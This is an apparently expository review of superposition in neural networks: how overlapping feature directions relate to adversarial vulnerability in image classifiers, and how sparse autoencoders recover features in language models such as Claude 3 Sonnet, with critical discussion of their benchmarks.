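For example, suppose class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has the direction (0, 1), so an attack from class 1 to class 2 uses the difference (−1, 1). If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), its inner product with the difference is zero, and the attack leaves the evidence for class 3 unchanged. If class 3 instead has the direction (0.71, −0.71), the inner product is −1.41, compared with −1 for class 1 and 1 for class 2. The attack then changes the evidence for class 3 more than the evidence for either the original or the target class.

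Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with attacks from projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the loss while staying within a size limit. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of 0. This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it appears, because in a linear network the gradient of the difference between two scores is exactly the vector in the formula, so a gradient attack would follow it even without overlap. Shi and colleagues also point out that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

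Removing the overlap is a more informative test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed at every size tested. Changing the network's answer required giving another class more evidence, which also changed the correct answer. As the number of classes per dimension increased, the share of inputs the network still classified correctly under attack (robust accuracy) fell steeply.

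| Robust accuracy with | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also increases the number that score close to the highest for each input, so overlap may not explain the whole decline. In a further test, the researchers kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not affect that class's inputs.

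The same theory could explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Rotating all of a network's directions together doesn't change their inner products, so two networks with the same arrangement have the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues used correlations in the training data to influence the arrangement. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to be active in pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations ran in a circle, so that each class was often active with its neighbours, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred. Shared geometry is a plausible reason for the increase, though the data also differed between the three conditions.

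### Ordinary corruption and attacks on images

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, which treat small patches of an image as tokens, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores, so that the ten classes had to share two, three, five or ten dimensions. They then tested the models against attacks that could change each colour value by at most 2/255 of its range. They also tested them against ordinary corruption, using CIFAR-10-C, a version of the dataset with 15 types of corruption such as blur, noise and weather effects.

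| Dimensions for ten classes | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under ordinary corruption | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

At every width, the networks kept 85% to 87% of their clean accuracy under ordinary corruption. The attacks changed colours by less than 1% of their range but brought accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing. A network's tolerance of ordinary corruption therefore doesn't predict how well it withstands attacks.

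Stevinson and colleagues use this comparison to argue that low capacity alone doesn't explain the vulnerability, since it should have reduced both kinds of robustness together in narrower networks. But the comparison also casts doubt on the idea that overlap between class directions is the main cause. The average absolute cosine between class directions fell from 0.61 with two dimensions to 0.12 with ten, while accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. Something else must make the widest networks vulnerable, perhaps overlap in earlier layers or something unrelated to superposition. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not necessary.

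The overlap did affect how the attacks changed the scores of other classes. One attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship. The researchers compared each attack's effect on the scores of uninvolved classes with a prediction based only on the class directions. The average correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The high value is partly due to arithmetic, since two numbers determine all ten scores in the narrowest network. In networks without the narrow layer, increasing weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of dimensions that held most of the variation from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

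Vision transformers trained from different random starting points arranged the CIFAR-10 classes in similar ways, with cat close to dog. But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a model pretrained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100% and the order of the classes varied at random between runs. Shared class geometry would not explain any transfer of attacks between such networks.

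A test on CLIP, a larger image model, compared attacks with random noise. The researchers selected images that the model misclassified after an attack. With random noise instead, the model classified 98% of the same images correctly.

### Adversarial training and the amount of superposition

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) goes further and suggests that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. A network can use negative biases to suppress small interference, but an attacker can coordinate many small contributions until their sum exceeds the bias, and then do the same at the next layer. For an attack of fixed size on a single layer, this sum is limited to about 4ε in the running example, although Gorton and Lewis write that it can become arbitrarily large. Their argument therefore requires either a very large number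 of features per dimension or amplification over several layers.

Their experiments with small autoencoders (100 features in 20 dimensions) support a link in both directions between superposition and adversarial vulnerability. Sparser features led to more features per dimension and greater vulnerability, apart from an unexplained dip when the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training lowered both. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of the overlaps also matters.

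The evidence from larger networks is less direct, because nobody has a way to change the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that were adversarially trained against attacks of different strengths. On each version, they trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. With the number of active directions held fixed, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. Late in the network, attacked images also activated two to four times as many directions as clean images did. Neither result measures overlap, and activations that vary in fewer ways would also be easier to reconstruct, however much their features overlapped.

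Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can have the opposite effect. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity and defined the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four features with equal shares give an F of 4, while four with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition.

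Bereska and colleagues trained image classifiers against attacks of increasing strength. The effective number of features as much as doubled in tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60% in tasks with ten. Networks with a single layer of eight neurons lost features, while those with 512 neurons gained them, even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the effective number of features fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in deep ones. They suggest that networks with spare capacity add features that help them resist attacks, while networks without it have to drop some. This doesn't explain all of their results. In some tasks with three classes, for example, moderate attacks during training raised the number of features and stronger ones lowered it.

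These results contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces the number of features, but they don't show that overlap increased. F doesn't depend on the features' directions, so it would also rise if a network used the same orthogonal features more evenly. The two ResNet results may be compatible. Gorton and Lewis used networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and Bereska and colleagues would expect a harder task to favour fewer features.

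A third account, proposed by Elimadi (2026) in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reverses the usual explanation. It holds that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, and that superposition falls because fewer features remain. Ilyas and colleagues had argued in 2019 that image classifiers rely partly on such features, which predict the label but can be flipped by small perturbations. Elimadi tested the proposal in a 20-dimensional autoencoder with 30 strong features (values up to 6) and 70 weak ones (values up to 0.2). Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

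The chosen values made this outcome almost unavoidable. The attacks were a tenth as long as the average input. That gave them a length of about 1 in this setup, roughly five times the largest value of a weak feature. Elimadi also restricted the test to a range of sparsity in which adversarial training had consistently removed more features than ordinary training. Still, the proposal raises a problem for the strong claim. A feature that an attacker can easily flip adds to the error even if it has a dimension to itself. Dropping it would make the network more robust and reduce superposition, even if overlap had not caused the vulnerability.

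The disagreement is hard to settle because the measures differ, and most of them can change for reasons other than overlap.

| Study | Measure of superposition | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, Gorton and Lewis (small networks), Elimadi | Total squared length of the feature directions, per dimension | Longer or shorter directions |
| Gorton and Lewis (ResNet18) | Reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder | Simpler activations |
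| Bereska and colleagues | Effective number of features per neuron | More even use of the same features |
| Stevinson and colleagues | Average absolute cosine between class directions | Number and similarity of the classes |

Only the average cosine measures overlap directly, and it covers only the class directions at the end of the network. A better experiment would reduce the overlap between features throughout a large network, keep the features the same, and measure how robustness changes. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) examines how intervening on one feature of a language model affects others, but leaves open whether more orthogonal features would make a model less vulnerable.

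### Gradual degradation depends on the direction of the damage

The prediction of gradual degradation can hold only for damage that isn't aligned with the features. In the running example, random noise of length 4, half the activation's length, pushes an average of only 0.01 of the 64 active features below the threshold. A chosen change of the same length could remove 16 of them completely, because the sum of 16 nearly orthogonal directions of length 1 has a length of about √16 = 4. Removing a single feature takes a change of length 1, an eighth of the activation's length.

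A single readout still changes in proportion to the size of an aligned perturbation, but about 64 times as fast as it typically does under random noise. The network therefore fails at a much smaller perturbation size, though not necessarily more abruptly. This would also be true of a code without overlap, as with direct changes to the activation in general.

None of these attack experiments used a language model, where an attacker usually has to choose whole tokens rather than adjust thousands of feature values by tiny amounts. But accidental damage to text also differs from random noise in the activations. Deleting the word "not" changes a few specific features a great deal, so a model that tolerates random noise may still fail when one word is missing.

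## The features active at a single token

The calculations so far used 64 unnamed active features for each input. For language models, researchers have listed actual features active at particular tokens, because sparse autoencoders let them estimate the feature directions.

Each feature's readout divides activation space into a region where the readout exceeds some threshold and a region where it doesn't. If several features are active at a token, the token's activation lies where their above-threshold regions intersect. For example, the earlier passage in French that mentions a dog had the activation 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). Its inner product is 2.6 with the French direction and 2.2 with the dog direction, so with a threshold of 0.5 the activation lies in both features' above-threshold regions.

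When directions overlap, interference can also place a vector in an intersection. For example, a French passage without a dog has the activation (2, 0), which still gives a dog readout of 1.2.

### The word "Bridge"

*Scaling Monosemanticity* lists the five features in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet that were most active on "Bridge" in the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge".

| Feature, from most to least active | What it records about the token |
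|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge | The thing that the whole phrase names |
| The word "bridge" in several languages | The word itself |
| Words in phrases involving "Golden Gate" | The neighbouring words |
| "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, in several languages | The word's role as part of a name |
| Names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square | The broader category |

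None of the five features indicates that the text is in English, and none is specifically about the next word. The top feature also had the highest average activation in the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek.

A single feature can carry information about the current token, the format of the text and what is likely to come next. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes such a feature in a small one-layer language model. It is active mainly on single digits in base64 text, which represents binary data as letters and digits. The feature makes other base64 tokens more likely to come next, but it raises the probability of digits much less. This is because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a second digit almost never follows a single-digit token.

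### What attention adds

The word "Bridge" has the same embedding whether the text is about San Francisco or dentistry. An MLP transforms only the vector at its own position, so its output cannot depend on which meaning applies unless attention has already added that information to the vector.

Attention modules consist of several heads. Each head gives every position s, up to and including the current one, a weight aₛ, which depends on how well a vector computed from the current token matches one computed from the token at s. The head then changes the current activation h to

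h + Σ aₛMhₛ,

where M is a learned matrix. Once the weights are set, this step is linear, so it can carry features along. For example, if an earlier token has a feature with direction w and value 2, and its weight is 0.6, the current token receives 1.2 × Mw. The direction Mw can be the same as w, or it can be a different one that records that the feature occurred earlier in the text.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* gives an example in which John says that he wants to be alone and the text ends with "John feels". The researchers switched off one feature at a time and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" as the next word. Two features had the largest effect. One represents a wish to be alone and was active from the word "alone" onwards. The other represents sadness and was active on "John feels", although neither of those words is sad.

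In another example, Claude 3 Sonnet was prompted for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball and correctly completed the prompt with "Sacramento". The five features with the largest effect on this answer represent Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, although the prompt didn't mention California, Los Angeles or the Lakers. When the model was instead prompted for the team's biggest rival, the Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

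The features that matter most for an answer are not always the most active. Across the Sacramento prompt, the Lakers feature ranked 70th by strength and the California feature 97th. A list of the five strongest features, like the one for "Bridge", can therefore leave out those that determine what the model does next. The researchers call the Sacramento example somewhat cherry-picked. For some other prompts, they found mostly features tied to the words of the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between.

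Information from earlier tokens also uses some of the activation's capacity. In the running example, if attention raised the number of active features from 64 to 128, the interference on each readout would rise from 0.125 to about 0.18.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody knows the feature directions of a language model in advance. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains how one might find them. If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, one can search for a set in which a few directions are always enough to rebuild an activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a set, called a dictionary. It reverses the order of the toy autoencoders described earlier, expanding an activation into many feature values and then compressing them back.

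1. **Data.** Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and save the activation vector h at one layer for each token.
2. **Encoder.** The SAE estimates the value of each feature as fᵢ = ReLU(⟨eᵢ, h⟩ + bᵢ), where eᵢ is a learned vector and bᵢ a learned bias.
3. **Decoder.** It rebuilds the activation as ĥ = c + Σ fᵢwᵢ, where the wᵢ are the learned feature directions and c is a constant vector.
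4. **Loss.** Training adjusts all of these numbers to make ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖wᵢ‖ as small as possible.

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by the constant λ. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise lower it by making the values tiny and the directions long, without making the values any sparser.

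Penalising the size of the values has the side effects of making the estimates too small and setting small values to 0. For a single direction of length 1 with true value t, the loss is (t − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = t − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a true value of 1 comes out as 0.8, and any value below 0.2 comes out as 0.

Merging features that occur together also lowers the penalty. Writing the activation (2.6, 0.8) as 2 × French plus 1 × dog gives a penalty of 3λ. A single direction for "French text that mentions a dog" would need a value of only 2.72, the length of the vector, so the penalty would be 2.72λ. A dictionary has limited space, so a merged direction is worth including only for combinations that are common enough.

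Two newer rules avoid penalising the size of feature values. A top-k SAE keeps the k largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Its penalty depends on the number of active features, not their strength, and that number can vary from token to token.

The encoder is much weaker than the sparse optimisation methods discussed earlier. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself cannot access, whereas the encoder has nearly the same structure as an MLP layer.

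The encoder vector for a feature usually differs from the feature's direction. In the one-layer model, three features for different kinds of base64 text had similar directions, but their encoder vectors pointed further apart, which reduced the interference between them. The readout vector (1, −0.75) likewise reduced the interference between French and dog. Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder vector and its direction.

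### A one-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet

Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer, and Sharkey and colleagues later introduced the SAE version. Bricken and colleagues published an especially detailed test in October 2023.

"Towards Monosemanticity" studied a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activation vectors and mostly studied one with 4,096. Of that SAE's features, 168 were never active in a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million.

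To measure fidelity, they replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and compared how much this worsened the model's text prediction with how much removing the MLP did. The dictionary of 4,096 features preserved 79% of the MLP's benefit, and the one with 131,072 preserved 94.5%.

One author also scored how interpretable 162 features and neurons were, without knowing which were which. On a scale up to 14, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

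The SAE found a feature for Arabic script, which no single neuron clearly represented. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The feature's direction had 27 entries of at least 0.1 in size, so the feature was spread over many neurons.

To check whether the model used the features, Bricken and colleagues subtracted a feature's contribution from the activations and let the model continue. Without the Arabic feature, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. They also did the opposite, now known as steering. They fixed a feature at a high value while the model wrote, and the text matched their interpretation of the feature. These tests are fairly strong evidence, because the SAE had learned only from the activations, not from their effect on the output.

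*Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in May 2024, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. The researchers trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions on the residual stream in the middle of the model. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. If 35% of the variance is missing, the error is still large, typically 59% as long as the activation's deviation from its average, since √0.35 ≈ 0.59.

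Many directions in the larger dictionaries also went unused. In the dictionary of 34 million, about 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so about 12 million were active at least once.

The steering tests changed the model's behaviour in striking ways:

- With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the bridge.
- With a feature for errors in code at three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. At a large negative value, it ignored a real bug and gave the output that correct code would have produced.
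- With a feature for addition at five times its maximum, the model claimed that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would return 3.

Such large values never occur in ordinary text, so these tests show that later layers respond to the directions, but not how they use them at normal strength. The experiments that switched off features in the John and Kobe Bryant prompts are better evidence of how later layers use features at normal strength.

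Weak activity was harder to interpret than strong activity. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, was also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers suggest several possible reasons for weak activity, including interference from overlapping directions and flaws in the SAE. A feature's value may also reflect how closely the text matches the concept.

### How many features are active in newer models

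The numbers of active features reported for SAEs on open models are mostly choices made by researchers. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU SAEs on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For the smallest, they set targets of 80 and 160 active features per token. *Less is Enough* (2026), which uses SAE features to create varied training data, fixed the number at values from 10 to 40.

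| Study | Directions in the dictionary | Active features per token | What sets the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | 1 million to 34 million | Fewer than 300 on average | Strength of the sparsity penalty |
| He and colleagues, smallest model | About 16,000 or 65,000 | 80 or 160 on average | Target chosen in advance |
| *Less is Enough* | About 16,000 to 131,000 | 10 to 40 | Top-k rule |

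The 64 active features in the running example are within this range, but none of these studies measured how many features a model actually has active at a token. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) cites Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's discussion of how choosing an unsuitable number of active features can make an SAE mix features together.

The variance explained doesn't determine the right number of active features. In experiments by He and colleagues, this number had a limited effect on the variance explained, but allowing more active features generally preserved more of the language model's performance. The additional features were evidently small parts of the activation that still affected the output, like the Lakers feature in the Sacramento prompt.

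The variance explained is also a poor guide to how many features a model has. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* reports that a dictionary of about 16,000 directions levelled off at 64% of the variance. In Claude 3 Sonnet, dictionaries up to 2,000 times as large explained at least 65%. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance without a direction for every feature. The figures come from different experiments, though, so they don't show that the small dictionary was as good as the larger ones.

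He and colleagues also tested steering. They looked for features that were often and strongly active while a model refused a harmful request, and report that activating selected ones made the models more likely to refuse. They counted any answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so this measure can't show whether the rest of the answer made sense.

### Many features at one token don't require overlap

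The five features on "Bridge" are an example of composition. A long list of features at one token is not evidence of superposition, because even 300 active features could all have directions at right angles to each other in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions.

Only the model's total number of features could force their directions to overlap. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, but 12 million directions at right angles would need a residual stream at least 12 million numbers wide. The one-layer model has 3,636 feature directions in 512 dimensions, even after excluding the 460 features that were rarely or never active.

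This argument works only if the learned directions correspond to separate features of the model, which researchers dispute. One reason for doubt is that SAEs find many features that each respond to a word in a particular context. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries had more than a hundred features that responded mainly to "the", including separate ones for "the" in mathematics and in physics. Olah calls this a local code, as opposed to a compositional code, which would have one feature for "the" and another for physics.

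Whether a model uses a compositional or a local code greatly affects how many feature directions it needs. Suppose it has to distinguish 100 common words in 100 subjects. A compositional code needs 200 directions, which fit into 512 dimensions at right angles, while a local code needs 10,000, which is too many to fit that way.

Bricken and colleagues consider two explanations for the features they found. The first is that the model may use a compositional code, which the sparsity penalty has merged into a local one, as in the example of French and dog. The dictionary would then overstate how many features the model has. The second is that the model itself may use a local code, because it allows sharper predictions. With separate features for "the" and physics, the score of each possible next word is the sum of the two features' contributions, so the model cannot favour words that are likely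 only after "the" in physics. Bricken and colleagues think the second explanation is at least partly right.

A dictionary can also contain too few features. Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They suspect that the model has many more features than they found. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how common it was. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion active directions to include a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. But a combination of other features may still represent a concept that lacks its own. For instance, features for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City.

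### Reading or editing one feature disturbs others

Only the features active at a token can interfere with each other there, but they may overlap more than random directions do. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the directions closest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature represent related things, such as Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco. Bricken and colleagues suspect that related features have similar directions mainly because they have similar effects on the output. If two such features have an overlap of 0.3 and both have a value of 1, measuring either one along its direction gives 1.3 instead of 1. Random directions in the running example overlap by only about 0.016.

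Errors in reading a feature carry over into attempts to remove it. In the example with French and dog, the activation is (2.6, 0.8) and the true French value is 2. Subtracting 2 × (1, 0) leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is the dog feature. But the simple readout of French is 2.6, and subtracting 2.6 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8). The dog readout is now 0.64 instead of 1, so removing French has also removed about a third of the dog feature. If the two directions were at right angles, the French readout would be correct and removing French would leave the dog feature intact.

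Adding to a feature causes the same problem, because adding an amount c of feature i changes the simple readout of feature j by c⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩. Later layers can avoid only some of this change by using other readout vectors.

The effect can be large when researchers steer with extreme values. Suppose someone raises one of the 64 active features in the running example from 1 to 10. The sum of the squared values rises from 64 to 163, so the interference on each readout rises from 0.125 to √(163/4,096) ≈ 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, about 400 inactive features would then appear active, compared with two before the edit. Related features would be affected most, since an overlap of 0.3 with the raised feature would increase their readouts by 2.7.

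If the transformer then rescaled the activation to its original length, the number of falsely active features would return to about two, but the other 63 active features would shrink to 0.63. About 10 of them would fall below the threshold.

Part of this disturbance would occur even without overlap. If the feature directions were at right angles, rescaling would still shrink the other features to 0.63, but without interference they would all stay above the threshold. An unwanted side effect of steering therefore does not by itself show that two directions overlap.

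Composition can also make an edit less effective than expected. If someone removed the Golden Gate Bridge feature from the token "Bridge", the features for phrases with "Golden Gate" and for names of bridges would remain, and together they nearly identify the bridge. Attention may also have copied the information to later tokens. In the example about John, the feature for wanting to be alone was active at every token from "alone" onwards, so removing it at one position would leave it at the others.

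## How far recovered features show that directions overlap

The researchers who train an SAE choose how many directions it has, and they choose more than the layer has dimensions. If they choose 65,536 directions for a layer of width 4,096, many of those directions have to overlap, even if the model's own features are all at right angles. Overlap between an SAE's directions is therefore evidence of superposition only if those directions match the model's.

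An SAE can also create overlap that isn't in the model when it merges features that often occur together. Suppose the model stores only two features, French in the direction (1, 0) and dog in the direction (0, 1), which don't overlap. If the SAE adds a merged direction, (0.71, 0.71), its dictionary has three directions in a plane, and the merged one has an inner product of 0.71 with each of the others.

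### Four claims about a recovered feature

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. Four levels matter here, and researchers test them in different ways.

| Claim | Usual test | How the test can succeed with a wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| The feature can be decoded | A probe predicts it from the activation | The probe can add up several other features |
| The direction is identified | Comparison with the true direction | It can't, but the true direction must be known |
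| The reconstruction preserves behaviour | The model runs on the reconstruction instead of the activation | Many different dictionaries can rebuild the same vector |
| The model uses the feature | Researchers remove or strengthen it and watch the output | A direction close to the true one also works |

Overlap is a property of directions, so showing it depends on identification. The other three claims can hold even when identification fails. For example, a dictionary containing every neuron's axis in both its positive and negative directions rebuilds any activation exactly and so preserves behaviour, but it isn't sparse and doesn't identify the feature directions. Steering can also succeed with a poor estimate of a feature's direction, because adding a vector whose cosine similarity with the true direction is only 0.6 still raises the feature's readout by 60% of the vector's length.

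Decoding is the weakest evidence of the four. Hänni and colleagues proved that a suitable MLP with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable by a linear map. Shi and colleagues point out that a probe can therefore succeed on a feature that training did not create.

Feature directions can be identified from activations only because features are sparse. Suppose French has direction (1, 0) and dog has direction (0.6, 0.8). If most tokens have only one of the two features, most activations lie along two rays, which point in the feature directions. If French and dog always occur together with values of 2 and 1, every activation lies on the single ray through (2.6, 0.8), and no method can recover the two directions from the activations alone. Real features fall somewhere between these two cases.

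According to Shi and colleagues, Chen and colleagues proved that one type of sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers the true features if the activations arise in a specified way, while Cui and colleagues found that the best solutions for standard SAEs recover them only when the features are extremely sparse. A positive result applies to a language model only if the model's activations meet the assumptions, and finding a recognisable label for a feature doesn't show that they do.

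### Good reconstructions from wrong directions

Artificial data allow a direct test of whether SAEs identify the true feature directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct number of directions and of active features.

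When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One of these three had a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, the top-k SAE, found 99.9% of the directions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k SAE found 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them belonging to the most common features.

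This test was difficult because 20 active features in 100 dimensions produce interference of about √(20/100) ≈ 0.45 on a simple readout, compared with 0.125 in the running example. But the success of the top-k SAE shows that the activations still contained the information, at least when the features were equally common.

The low percentages in the more realistic test are also less bad than they seem, because an SAE that misses most features can still find those that matter on a typical input. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. However, SAEs that found 7% of the features explained as much variance as one that found 43%, so variance explained is nearly useless for measuring how well an SAE identifies features.

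### Dictionaries that stay near random directions

Nobody knows the true feature directions in a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can at least distinguish a fully trained SAE from a partly random one. They trained SAEs with 73,728 directions on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with a width of 2,304. In some, they froze the feature directions or the encoder vectors at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

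| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the one or five most relevant SAE features, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing test swaps SAE feature values between two subjects, such as Paris and Tokyo, and checks whether the model's answers change for the intended fact (the country) but not for others (the language). Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each feature from the examples that activated it most strongly, then predict from the description where the feature would be active. The predictions were 90% accurate for the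 fully trained dictionary and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

They conclude that the partly random dictionaries match the trained ones, and that the standard tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. The second conclusion is well supported, but "match" is too strong, because no single baseline comes close to the trained dictionaries on every test. The frozen directions do well at probing but poorly at editing, and the soft-frozen ones do the reverse. Across two models and several types of SAE, the trained dictionary was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

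The editing scores average success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen directions score barely above that. In a later layer of Gemma, every dictionary, including the trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test is uninformative for that layer.

The soft-frozen dictionary is less random than it seems, because a direction can be useful without reaching a true feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within the permitted range of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a direction made of 0.8 times its random starting point plus 0.6 times the feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the feature, while two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of 0.02. Even under the strictest limit tested, 0.95, a direction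 could reach a similarity of about 0.31.

The descriptions probably worked so well because this dictionary's encoder, which determines when a feature is active, was also trained. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of the features had descriptions more than 70% accurate.

Noise in the benchmarks may account for some of the near-ties. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, evaluated a single SAE for the same Gemma layer five times with different random seeds. For probing with one feature, a difference between two single runs was reliable only if it was at least 0.035. The gap between the trained dictionary and the frozen directions is smaller than this, and the gap between the trained and soft-frozen dictionaries is larger. When Chanin compared four closely related SAEs, only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.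 The probing test was much more precise with 113 datasets than in the five-dataset version that Korznikov and colleagues used.

Defenders of SAEs could also say that groups of directions, rather than single ones, represent the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with the five-feature probes, and the best baseline was only 3% to 8% behind the trained dictionary. They add that researchers label and steer single directions, so features that exist only as groups would undermine the main use of SAEs. Groups would be even less helpful for studying overlap, because the inner products between their members need not correspond to anything in the model.

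### Features in untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs find interpretable features even in transformers with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues list this result among the method's documented limitations, but the features may still be real. An untrained transformer gives each token in its vocabulary a random embedding, and 50,000 random embeddings in 2,304 dimensions overlap slightly. If an SAE finds a direction for a common word in such a model, both the direction and its overlap with other directions are real.

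But this overlap comes from the random starting weights and the size of the vocabulary, not from training, and the later layers have not learned to use these directions. Interpretable features in a trained model could likewise reflect patterns in the text that almost any network would pass along. Intervention tests, such as removing the Arabic feature from the one-layer model, are more useful because an untrained model has no ability to predict Arabic that removing a feature could damage.

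### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries has a hundred or more features for "the". If the model itself distinguishes these cases, as they think it partly does, a larger dictionary shows the model in finer detail. Even then, the number of features found depends on the size of the dictionary, which is a problem because the argument for superposition depends on how many features the model has.

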